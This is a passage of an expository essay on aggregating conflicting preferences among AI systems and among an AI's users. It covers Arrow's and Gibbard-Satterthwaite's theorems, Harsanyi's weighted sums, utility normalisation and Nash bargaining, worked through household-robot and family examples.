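# Aggregating conflicting preferences between AI systems and between an AI's users, and whether AGI needs a theory of normativity to do it

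## Two versions of the problem and the concepts they share

Preference aggregation means turning the preferences of several parties into one collective choice or ranking, as a committee does when it votes. Social choice theory, the field that studies such procedures, took its modern form in the 1950s, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none of them can meet a few modest-looking requirements at once. The problem arises in artificial intelligence in two ways, because AI systems with different goals may need to act together, and a single AI system may have to serve people who want incompatible things.

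Suppose one AI system works to produce as much steel as possible, another works to keep as much land as possible under forest, and both could use the same valley of 100 square kilometres. A fight would ruin 40 square kilometres and leave the winner with the other 60. If each system is equally likely to win, each can expect 30 square kilometres from fighting, but would get 50 from an even split. Both therefore have a reason to settle on a single plan for the valley.

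In the other case, from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), a couple buy a household robot and then give it conflicting commands. Suppose they are Ana and Ben, and the robot has enough battery for one job this afternoon. Ana has told it to mend the fence, and Ben has told it to clear the attic. It could also cook dinner for the guests, which neither ordered but neither would much mind.

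Both cases involve several sets of preferences but allow only one decision, so both need an aggregation rule: a procedure that takes in the parties' preferences and returns a choice, a ranking or a lottery over the options. But the steel system can walk away from the talks, or threaten to burn the forest unless it gets 70 square kilometres, while Ana and Ben have little to threaten the robot with. They are its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts. An AI may have millions of principals, they may have unequal authority (one owns the device, another is a guest), and they may be absent when the machine has to decide. The line between the two cases is not sharp, because principals can also walk away before the machine exists. Critch also considers two nations that might build one very powerful AI together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each may build its own and race the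 other, with less time to make either machine safe.

### Preferences, utilities and the missing common unit

The simplest way to describe what Ana wants is with a preference ordering, a ranking of the options that may contain ties. It has to be complete (for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers the fence to dinner and dinner to the attic, she prefers the fence to the attic). Ana ranks the fence first, dinner second and the attic third, and Ben ranks them in the reverse order.

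An ordering doesn't determine how Ana would choose between gambles, such as dinner for certain against a coin flip between fence and attic. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out consistency conditions for such choices, now called the VNM axioms. Preferences over gambles must be complete and transitive, as before. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if A is better than B, a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is better than the same gamble with B in place of A. A party who meets all four conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The utility function is the list of numbers, one for each outcome, that makes this true.

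Ana's worst option, the attic, gets a utility of 0, and her best, the fence, gets 1. Dinner's utility for her is the chance of the fence, with the attic otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as dinner for certain. If that chance is 70 per cent, dinner has a utility of 0.7. Suppose the same procedure gives Ben 0 for the fence, 0.6 for dinner and 1 for the attic.

The 0 and 1 were arbitrary, and any other pair would have worked as long as the better option got the higher number. Temperature can likewise be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by ten doesn't change his preferences, so he still finds dinner as good as a 60 per cent chance of the attic. But it greatly changes the total of the two utilities.

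| | Fence | Dinner | Attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | **1.3** | 1 |
| Total, Ben's numbers times ten | 1 | 6.7 | **10** |
| Total, Ana's numbers times ten | **10** | 7.6 | 1 |

Each of the three jobs ranks first under one of three equally correct descriptions of the same two people. Changing the zero point can also change which job is chosen. A rule that picks the job with the best result for whoever is worse off chooses dinner from the first two rows, because the lower number for dinner is 0.6 and the lower number for each of the other jobs is 0. Adding 5 to all of Ben's numbers again changes nothing about Ben, but it makes Ana the worse off for every job, so the same rule now picks the fence.

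"Ben wants this more than Ana does" has no meaning in terms of their utility functions alone, so comparing them requires a further assumption. One option is to set everybody's worst option at 0 and best at 1, but this gives a person who barely cares about the outcome as much influence as a person who cares desperately. John Harsanyi's theorem on weighted sums leaves open which multipliers to use before adding the utilities.

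Even without a common unit, we can tell whether an option is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option would make one party better off without making another worse off. Leaving the robot on its charger all afternoon fails this test if both owners would prefer dinner. Tossing a coin between fence and attic also fails, because its expected utility is 0.5 for each owner, compared with 0.7 and 0.6 for dinner. (Critch's formal definition is slightly weaker, because a policy fails only if some other policy is better for both parties.) Fence, dinner and attic all pass. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out wasteful options but doesn't settle Ana and Ben's disagreement over these three.

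### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

The trouble with units comes back in another form when people vote, even though a ballot need only contain a ranking. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, mentions an AI assistant that helps a family plan a vacation. With just three family members, majority rule can fail to pick a destination. Suppose the mother ranks the destinations coast, mountains, city; the father ranks them mountains, city, coast; and the daughter ranks them city, coast, mountains. The coast then beats the mountains, the mountains beat the city, and the city beats the coast, each by two votes to one.

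The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Each person ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. An assistant that asked the family to vote on two destinations at a time would in effect make the choice itself by setting the order of the votes. If it starts with coast against mountains and then puts the winner against the city, the family goes to the city. If it starts with mountains against city, they go to the coast.

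Arrow's question was whether some cleverer procedure would do better. His theorem concerns rules that take one ordering from each of a finite number of people and give back a collective preference over the same options. The conditions, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) treats as standard, are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual orderings.
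- Social ordering: the result is always itself an ordering, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the collective ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every case, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x against y depends on how individuals rank x against y, and not on where they put any third option.

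No rule satisfies all five conditions if there are more than two options. Pairwise majority voting satisfies every condition except social ordering, which it violates in the family holiday example.

How much this matters depends on which condition can be dropped, and that differs between the two AI cases. Arrow demanded a result for every combination of orderings because he assumed that people choose the rule before anyone knows the preferences. That assumption fits a company that sells an assistant to strangers. It fits the steel and forest systems badly if each already knows the other's goal, because then there is only one combination of preferences to deal with, and the answer need not be consistent with what the rule would have done in others. The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson took this single-profile view of social welfare, and Arrow's theorem does not apply to it. Later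 authors proved impossibility theorems for a single profile, but they needed the stronger condition that the rule treat two pairs of options alike whenever the pattern of preferences over them is alike. Few people would want such a rule, because it would have to judge taking money from a rich man to give to a poor one the same as taking it from a poor man to give to a rich one, since in both cases the receiver is for it and the giver is against it.

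Even where the rule has to come first, preferences may still have some structure. Suppose three people share a thermostat, their favourite temperatures are 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. These preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never cycles and the median voter's favourite wins, which here is 20 degrees. With an even number of voters, ties can prevent majority voting from producing a consistent ordering. Hervé Moulin's remedy was to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed ballot. If Ana wants 18 degrees and Ben wants 23, a phantom at 20 makes the result 20 and a phantom at 25 makes it 23, so someone has to decide where to place the phantom.

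Independence is the condition that theorists most often give up. Arrow defended it by arguing that if a candidate dies after the poll, that candidate's place on the ballots should not affect the choice among the survivors. But the condition also applies to candidates who are still running. In Gerry Mackie's example, the American presidential election of 2000, it would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, conclude that a rule for combining rankings has to relax independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

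That allows a great many rules, and they can pick different winners from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options: 4 voters rank them ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B wins.

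Richer ballots can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If people grade the options ("good", "acceptable", "terrible") instead of only ranking them, then ordering the options by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem had left this possibility out. The method works only if "good" means roughly the same to everyone. If people's standards may differ widely, grades hold no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies. Utilities have a similar limitation. Amartya Sen proved that knowing how strongly each person prefers one thing to another does not remove the impossibility unless utilities are also comparable between people. The Ana and Ben table illustrates the same problem. Once there is an agreed common scale, Arrow's theorem no longer rules out adding the utilities up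 or favouring whoever is worst off, but the result depends on that scale.

### Honest reports and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The discussion so far has assumed that the rule uses everyone's true preferences. In practice it can use only the preferences people report, and they may get a better result by lying. *Manipulation and Strategic Voting* (Meir, 2016) gives a small example using the Borda count, with four options and 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for each voter's first to fourth choices. Two voters rank the options b, a, c, d and the third ranks them a, b, c, d, so b beats a by 8 points to 7. If the third voter falsely puts b last, b drops to 6 points and a, that voter's favourite, wins. No voter has changed their ranking of a against b, so the example also shows that the Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition.

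Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this weakness is general. A rule is manipulable if a person can sometimes get an outcome he prefers by submitting a false ranking, and strategy-proof if no one ever can. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) restates the theorem, which covers any rule that selects a single option from ranked ballots without using chance. Every such rule is manipulable, or dictatorial (one person is guaranteed his first choice among the possible outcomes), or has at most two possible outcomes.

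A lottery is of limited help. Gibbard showed that when a rule uses the ballots to set each option's probability of winning, it is strategy-proof only if it is a random mixture of two crude kinds of scheme, one in which a single voter's ballot decides everything and one in which only two fixed options can ever win. Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice is strategy-proof. So is drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them, though everyone may prefer a third option to both. If there are at least three options and the rule must never pick one that everybody ranks below another, only mixtures of dictatorships remain, such as drawing a ballot at random. If the lottery itself must be Pareto-optimal, only plain dictatorship remains. Drawing Ana's or Ben's ballot at random fails this last condition because it gives them the fence or the attic at even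 odds, and both would rather have dinner.

Structure in the preferences helps more. With single-peaked preferences, taking the median of the reported favourites is strategy-proof, even against groups who lie together. The person who wants 23 degrees gains nothing by asking for 28, because the median stays at 20, whereas an average would have moved from 20.3 to 22. Dasgupta and Maskin show that if any rule on a restricted set of preferences is strategy-proof and decisive, satisfies the Pareto and independence conditions, and treats all voters alike and all options alike, that rule is majority rule. Another remedy is to charge people for their influence on the outcome, but this assumes that everyone values money in the same simple way and that collecting payments is allowed.

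The risk of manipulation also depends on the number of parties. Meir reports that under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, the chance that manipulation can succeed in a randomly drawn election is about one over the square root of the number of voters. For a million voters that is one in a thousand, which a designer might accept, but for a household of three the chance is much higher. Even in a large electorate, under most common rules, an organised coalition of about the square root of the number of voters, or a thousand people in a million, can decide the winner in almost every election.

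### What the parties want, how to combine it, and who decides

The theorems concern one of three questions that are easy to confuse. Before anyone can combine preferences, someone has to find out what they are, which is called elicitation. *Aggregation* describes a smart pantry that notes how often its owner takes the Doritos and infers a liking for them, when the owner may be giving in to whatever is on the shelf. Doctors' prescribing shifts over the day as they tire, so a system that learned from their choices would record the effects of fatigue as preferences. No aggregation rule can repair inputs like these. The choice of rule also affects elicitation, because, as the Borda example shows, people choose what to report in light of how their reports will be combined.

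The second question is aggregation itself, or how to turn several sets of preferences into one decision. The third is who is entitled to choose the rule for doing so. Conitzer and colleagues point out that companies that train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers have to decide whose judgements to collect and how to combine them, and that most of the people who will live with the result have no part in either decision. No one has the authority to set a rule for the steel and forest systems, so a rule holds only if both accept it. Critch makes the same point about jointly owned machines. Unless the terms attract both parties, there will be no joint machine, and the question of whose values it "ought" to serve is moot.

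The deeper disagreement is about that "ought". Arrow called his own conditions "value judgments", and *Aggregation* says the same of the choice among voting rules. Normativity is whatever makes behaviour correct or incorrect, and it is what words like "should" and "ought" are about. A theory of normativity would explain what makes conduct correct and how an agent could find this out. One side holds that choosing an aggregation rule is already a decision about how one ought to act, so even an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work, could not choose well without such a theory. The other side holds that parties can settle on a rule by bargaining, voting or accepted authority, as people have always done, before anyone has such a theory.

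## Adding up utilities and choosing the weights

When every party has a utility function, the simplest aggregation rule is to multiply each function by a weight, add the results and choose the option with the highest total. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that a group whose preferences are consistent and respect unanimity must rank its options as a weighted sum would. His theorem doesn't determine the weights, which can change which option wins. In the example of Ana and Ben's robot, each of the three jobs came first under some choice of units. Much of the later work has tried to find a principled way to set the weights.

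### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has two premises. One is that each party's preferences obey the VNM axioms, and so do the group's. The other is a Pareto condition on gambles: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it too. It follows that the group's utility for any option x has the form

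U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c,

where u₁ to uₙ are the parties' utility functions, the w's are positive weights and c is a constant that makes no difference to any choice. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, also state when the weights are unique, once we have fixed the units of every utility function. For each party there must be two lotteries that differ in value for that party and for nobody else.

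Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose the robot brings Ana and Ben a piece of fruit each. Both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). An apple is worth *a* to Ana and a strawberry is worth *s* to Ben. The group's utility when both get coconuts is 0. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin:

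- Heads, Ana gets an apple and Ben a strawberry. Tails, both get coconuts.
- Heads, Ana gets an apple and Ben a coconut. Tails, Ana gets a coconut and Ben a strawberry.

In both gambles, Ana has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither cares which gamble they face, so the group must be indifferent too. Since the group maximises expected utility, its utility for giving Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry must equal its utility for giving Ana an apple and Ben a coconut, plus its utility for giving Ana a coconut and Ben a strawberry. If Ben is certain to get a coconut, only Ana's preferences matter to the group, so it values her apple at *a* times her banana. Likewise, if Ana is certain to get a coconut, it values Ben's strawberry at *s* times his banana. If the group's utility is w₁ for Ana's banana and w₂ for Ben's, its utility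 for the apple and the strawberry together is w₁*a* + w₂*s*, a weighted sum.

People who reject the conclusion usually reject one of the steps about gambles. The first gamble always leaves Ana and Ben equally lucky, while the second always disappoints exactly one of them. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first, and so deny that the group should be indifferent just because each member is. Others drop the independence axiom for the group, because they think tossing a coin between two equal claims is fairer than picking one. A weighted sum can never rank a coin toss strictly above both of its possible results.

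### What the weights do

The theorem can also be pictured geometrically. Suppose an assistant has three options, worth (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10) to its two users, and plot each as a point on a graph with one user's utility on each axis. Lotteries over the three options can achieve any point in the triangle between them, which is convex, meaning that it has no dents. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to pushing a straight line outwards, at a slope set by the weights, until it is about to leave the triangle. Because the triangle is convex, every Pareto-optimal point is the last point of contact, or one of several, for some slope. If the middle option were worth only (4, 4), it would not maximise the sum under any weights, but a coin toss between the other two options would give each user an expected utility of 5.

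If the first user has weight w and the second has 1 − w, the three totals are 10w, 6 and 10(1 − w). The compromise has the highest total when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. At exactly 0.6, it ties with the first user's favourite and with every lottery between the two. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) makes the general point that the weights match the slope of the Pareto frontier at the chosen point.

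Multiplying the second user's utilities by ten has the same effect here as it had with Ben's. The options become (10, 0), (6, 60) and (0, 100), and with equal weights their totals are 5, 33 and 50, so the third option wins. The second option, the compromise, wins only if the first user's weight is between about 0.87 and 0.94.

Fixing the weights doesn't always determine how to divide the valley. If the steel and forest systems each value land in proportion to its area, equal weights make every division a tie, and any difference between the weights gives all 100 square kilometres to one side. A weighted sum allows an even split but gives no reason to choose it, whereas the bargaining solutions in the next section give one.

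### Two ways to put utilities on one scale

The most common way to fix the units is to rescale each user's utilities to the 0-1 scale in Ana and Ben's table and add them with equal weights, which economists call relative utilitarianism. Whatever units the users started with, the three options above become (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1), so the compromise wins with a total of 1.2, against 1 for each of the others.

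Karni and Weymark derive the rule by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. If two people disagree equally strongly about two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent too. Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference by probability. If moving from one lottery to the other is worth as much to Ana as a 20-percentage-point rise in her chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst, her strength of preference is 0.2. If Ben's is 0.2 in the opposite direction, the two must cancel, which requires their weights to be equal. The proof is sound, but the measure of strength already uses the 0-1 scale. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that using it to compare people is a normative judgement, which treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not.

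Researchers also use other scales, often without much argument for them. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, notes that computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods usually make each person's utilities sum to one, and that some papers defend this only as the standard assumption. The choice of scale can affect real decisions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked each participant about 40 questions to learn how they would trade off goals such as survival after a transplant, deaths on the waiting list and equity. They then scaled each person's list of priorities to the same length (the square root of the sum of squares) and averaged the lists.

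They could also have made each list sum to one, which would describe any single person equally well. But suppose one participant cares only about waiting-list deaths and another cares equally about deaths and equity. Averaging lists that sum to one makes deaths count three times as much as equity, while averaging lists of equal length makes them count 2.4 times as much. The policy that Zilberstein and colleagues computed achieves 95 per cent of the combined utility that was possible in hindsight, compared with 66 per cent for the current American policy. Those figures measure how well each policy serves the combined priorities, but they don't measure whether the priorities were combined fairly.

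The main alternative to the 0-1 range is variance, the average squared distance of a party's utilities from their mean. Dividing each party's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives everyone a variance of one. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) argues for this, mostly for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, so the parties are theories. Its example is Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range scaling makes one lie count as much on the second theory as those ten billion lives of agony do on the first. Sophie therefore may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence in the second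 theory were only 0.000001 per cent. Similarly, under range scaling, a user who sorts everything into "fine" and "forbidden" would outweigh, in everyday decisions, a user whose scale has to leave room for rare catastrophes. Variance scaling reduces this advantage, because utilities that all sit at the two ends of the scale have a high variance.

The paper also offers two proofs that variance scaling gives everyone an "equal say". In one, a party's say is the distance between its utility function and complete indifference. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal say means equal variance, but if distance is the largest gap on any single option, the same argument yields range scaling. In the other, a party's say is how much it expects to gain, by its own standards, from a tiny increase in its weight when it knows nothing about the other parties. This again yields variance scaling. Counting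 how often the party changes the decision, rather than how much it gains, yields a third method. The proofs rule out some methods, but they don't single out variance scaling unless one already prefers the notion of distance or of power that leads to it.

### How an extra option can change the result

Both scalings violate Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the robot could also put Ana's piano out with the rubbish. Ana finds this so bad that she is indifferent between the attic, until now her worst option, and an even chance of the fence or losing the piano. Ben doesn't care about the piano and ranks this option equal last with the fence. Adding the option changes the robot's decision, even though nobody wants it or will choose it.

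| Total | Fence | Dinner | Attic | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, three options | 1 | **1.3** | 1 | – |
| Range, with the piano | 1 | 1.45 | **1.5** | 0 |
| Variance, three options | 2.39 | **3.13** | 2.43 | – |
| Variance, with the piano | 2.60 | 3.62 | **3.66** | 0 |

Adding the piano stretches Ana's scale, so the differences between her utilities for the original three jobs shrink and Ben gets his attic. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noticed as early as 1951 that an option nobody would choose can change the result in this way.

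Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, defend the violation. They distinguish two conditions that are easy to run together. One forbids the ranking of the available options from depending on how people feel about unavailable ones. The other forbids it from changing when an option leaves the menu. They prove that no rule can satisfy both if it also obeys the VNM axioms, respects unanimity and treats everyone alike. Weakening the first condition in a particular way leaves only 0-1 scaling over everything that could conceivably be on offer, and weakening the second leaves only 0-1 scaling over the current menu. (Both results require at least 2n + 4 conceivable options for n people.)

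Their example, taken from an earlier paper by Pearce, has five kindergarten children. Under one plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four out of five prefer the first plan. To see how little the extra toy matters to those four, a planner has to ask how they feel about other possibilities, such as dying themselves. On this view, the piano supplied real information, because it showed that Ana's dislike of the attic was mild compared with what she could have disliked.

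That defence works better for scaling over a fixed list of possibilities than for rescaling to the current menu. With only two options, rescaling to the menu gives each person's preferred option the same lead over the other, so adding up utilities amounts to counting votes. The family choosing between coast, mountains and city would then get the same cycle as under majority voting. *Statistical normalization methods* proves that every method that rescales to the menu can produce such cycles. It recommends scaling once, over all the decisions that might arise, weighted by how likely they are. This also lets some decisions matter more to one party than to another, but few designers could rank mending a fence among everything a robot might ever do.

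They would also have to decide what counts as one option. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post by a researcher who had worked on variance scaling, points out that listing the same option twice changes the variance but not the range. Mending the fence from the left and from the right would count as two options, although nobody cares about the difference. The post therefore finds that range scaling has the better formal properties. A reader replied that it is often impractical to search all of an agent's possible policies for the best and worst, whereas variance can be estimated from a sample.

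### Whether honesty pays

Suppose Ana and Ben have a lodger, Cara, who rates the fence 0.8, dinner 1 and the attic 0. If everyone reports honestly, range scaling gives dinner 2.3 and the fence 1.8, so dinner wins. But if Ana falsely rates dinner at 0, its total falls to 1.6 and she gets her fence. Variance scaling penalises the lie, because the lie spreads out her ratings and the scaling then shrinks them. In this case the penalty is too small, and the fence still wins by 3.97 to 3.77.

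Ana could profit because she knew the others' ratings, and so knew that dinner was the option to beat. Suppose instead that she knows nothing about the others, considers every pair of options equally likely to be in close contention, and has only a small influence on the total. Her chance of tipping the choice between two options is then proportional to the difference she reports between them, and what she gains by tipping it is the true difference. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to

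the sum, over all pairs of options A and B, of (u(A) − u(B)) × (v(A) − v(B)),

where u is her true utility function and v is the one she reports, after scaling. If the variance of v is fixed, this sum is largest when v is proportional to u, so she does best by telling the truth. If only the range of v is fixed, she does best by giving 1 to everything above her average and 0 to everything below it. With true utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, Ana would report 1, 1 and 0. That gains her about 8 per cent more than honesty under range scaling and about 4 per cent less under variance scaling. When everyone reports in this way, range scaling turns into approval voting, in which people simply mark the options they accept.

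Variance scaling rewards honesty in this sense. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with showing that it can resist strategic distortion when a party doesn't know the others' preferences. The parties must also share beliefs about the probabilities of the outcomes, because computing a variance requires a probability for each option. If Ana is sure that the attic has no chance but the rule gives it the same probability as the other options, she again has a reason to exaggerate the gap between fence and dinner. *Statistical normalization methods* accepts that comparing people this way requires a single set of probabilities for everyone, but argues that any consistent aggregation already needs one (a later section covers differing beliefs). These assumptions might nearly hold for one user among a million strangers, but they are unrealistic for a household or for two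 AI systems that can inspect each other's goals.

### Members who oppose others and members who care about them

If a new member of a group wants the exact opposite of what an existing member wants, any change that pleases one displeases the other. Every option is then Pareto-optimal, and Harsanyi's unanimity condition rules out almost nothing. Because the two utility functions are opposites, only the difference between their weights matters, so weights of 5 and 4 produce the same decisions as weights of 1 and 0. If the utilities are scaled by either range or variance and weighted equally, the two cancel. A hundred like-minded members joined by one such contrarian therefore act as 99 would, but in a group of two every option ties.

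The formal results differ on whether they cover this case. Karni and Weymark's assumptions exclude it, because no pair of lotteries can matter to only one of the two opponents. Dhillon and Mertens, who gave an earlier set of axioms for relative utilitarianism in 1999, have no result for members with identical or opposed preferences, as Peitler and Schlag note. Peitler and Schlag's theorems do cover such members. In practice, the problem is whether a member who opposes another should count at all. A group that forms by agreement has no reason to admit someone who can gain only at its expense. But someone whose tastes happen to be the reverse of Ana's has the same utility function as someone who opposes her out of spite. A rule that uses only preferences has to treat them alike, so any decision to exclude the spiteful one must rely on information other than preferences.

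A subtler problem is that adding utilities with equal weights gives less influence to people who care more about others. Suppose each of five siblings has a personal utility, measured on a common scale, and a total utility that also includes concern for the rest. Four of them add 0.1 times each sibling's total utility to their personal utility, while the eldest, Primus, adds 0.2 times each sibling's. Since each total depends on all the others, we have to solve for the five together. If we then add the totals with equal weights, Primus's personal utility counts 1.77 times and each other sibling's counts 1.94 times. Primus has about 8 per cent less influence than each of the others because he cares more about his siblings. If he cared about nobody, his personal utility would count 1.57 times and each of theirs 1.43 times, giving him a 10 per cent advantage.

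One response is that this isn't a problem, because Primus wants his siblings to do well. The group satisfies him partly by helping them, and correcting for this would override his actual preferences. The objection is that this gives agents a reason to be selfish or appear so. An agent that could choose its own values, as some AI systems might, would better satisfy its original preferences by joining the group as an egoist, and one that already cares about others has a reason to hide it.

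Possible fixes have drawbacks too. If each sibling's concern extends only to the others' personal wants, and not to their concern for third parties, the gap narrows but remains, at 1.4 to 1.5. Ignoring all concern for others would restore equal influence, but then the group would disregard something its members want. Without some limit on mutual concern, the calculation may not have a definite answer. For example, if two lovers care only about each other's utility, their utilities must be equal but could be any number.

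### Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism

Harsanyi regarded his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Amartya Sen objected in 1976, and John Weymark later made the objection precise. The theorem adds up numbers that represent preferences over gambles, but the VNM axioms don't guarantee that those numbers measure how well off anyone is.

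Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a case in which utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the total is about 3.2. A utilitarian would call these outcomes equally good, since both contain 10 units of well-being, but the sum of utilities is higher for the equal one. Ranking outcomes by this sum therefore reflects prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

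A defender of Harsanyi can close the gap by assuming what the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is better for someone than another exactly when it gives them higher expected well-being. This seems implausible at first, because it makes an even chance of doubling or losing all one's well-being exactly as good as keeping what one has. But Broome and Hilary Greaves suggest that well-being may have no definite quantities until we decide how to measure it. We could then adopt the hypothesis as part of what "twice as well off" means, though we could also measure well-being in other ways, such as by how many years in one state of health are worth a year in another.

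An AI system combining preferences doesn't need to settle this dispute, because Sen's objection is about what the total means and doesn't affect the mathematics. If the system's choices obey the VNM axioms and respect unanimity among its principals, it acts as if it were adding up their utilities with some set of weights, whether or not its designers chose those weights.

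## Bargaining over the gains and the role of threats

Suppose Ana and Ben find a dollar and will lose it unless they agree how to split it. If both value money in proportion to the amount, a weighted sum doesn't help, just as it didn't with the valley, because with equal weights every split ties. Bargaining theory can single out one split because it also uses the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. But this makes the result depend on what the parties could do to each other if the talks failed.

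### Nash's product rule

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational, equally skilled bargainers who know each other's preferences. He proposed that their settlement should meet four conditions:

- Scale invariance: changing the zero point or unit of either party's utility function doesn't change the settlement.
- Pareto-optimality: no available alternative is better for both.
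- Symmetry: if the two parties are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- Independence: if some options disappear but the settlement is still available, it remains the settlement.

The last condition usually goes by the same name as Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is about removing options from the menu.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. Among the options and lotteries that leave neither party worse off than the disagreement point, it picks the one with the largest product of gains,

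(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where the u's are the parties' utilities from the settlement and the d's are their utilities if they disagree. For the dollar, an even split has a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a 60–40 split has only 0.24. In the valley, the steel and forest systems could each expect 30 square kilometres from fighting, so the rule gives them 50 each. If the steel system were twice as likely to win the fight, it could expect 40 and the forest system 20, and the settlement would be 60 to 40.

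Using the product also removes the problem of units. Suppose the household robot stays on its charger unless Ana and Ben agree, and each finds that exactly as bad as their least favourite job. Dinner then has a product of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, the fence and the attic have 0, and no lottery has a higher product than dinner. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten makes every product ten times as large, so dinner still wins. Adding the option of throwing out Ana's piano, which made the attic win under range scaling, doesn't change the result either.

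To prove this, we can choose the zero points so that the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the units so that the option with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No available option can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that option and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1. All the options therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one edge along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If everything in the square were available, symmetry and Pareto-optimality would select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable options does not remove (1, 1), so by independence it is still the settlement.

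In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so letting Bill keep it would raise the total gain from 17 to 18. But Bill would then gain 14 and Jack 4, a product of only 56. If the numbers were dollars and the two could pay each other, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack 5 dollars, leaving each 9 dollars better off.

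Since the settlement is Pareto-optimal, it also maximises a weighted sum of the parties' gains, as we would expect from Harsanyi's theorem. Each party's weight is one divided by their gain from the settlement. Ana's weight is 1/0.7 and Ben's is 1/0.6, so the weighted totals are 1.43 for the fence, 1.67 for the attic and 2 for dinner. But we can calculate these weights only after finding the settlement.

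Like the 0-1 scale, the rule doesn't account for who cares more, but bargaining over several decisions at once partly makes up for this. Suppose Ana values getting her way at 10 on the choice of restaurant and 1 on the choice of furniture, Ben values getting his at 1 and 10, and neither gets anything if they disagree. Bargaining over each decision separately leads to two coin tosses, with an expected total value of 5.5 for each person. Bargaining over both together gives Ana the restaurant and Ben the furniture, worth 10 to each. An assistant that settles its users' disputes one at a time would miss such trades.

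### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Under Nash's independence condition, Ana could lose all the options that strongly favour her while Ben kept all of his, and the settlement would not change. This is odd because in a real negotiation she might have offered to give up her extreme demands if he gave up his.

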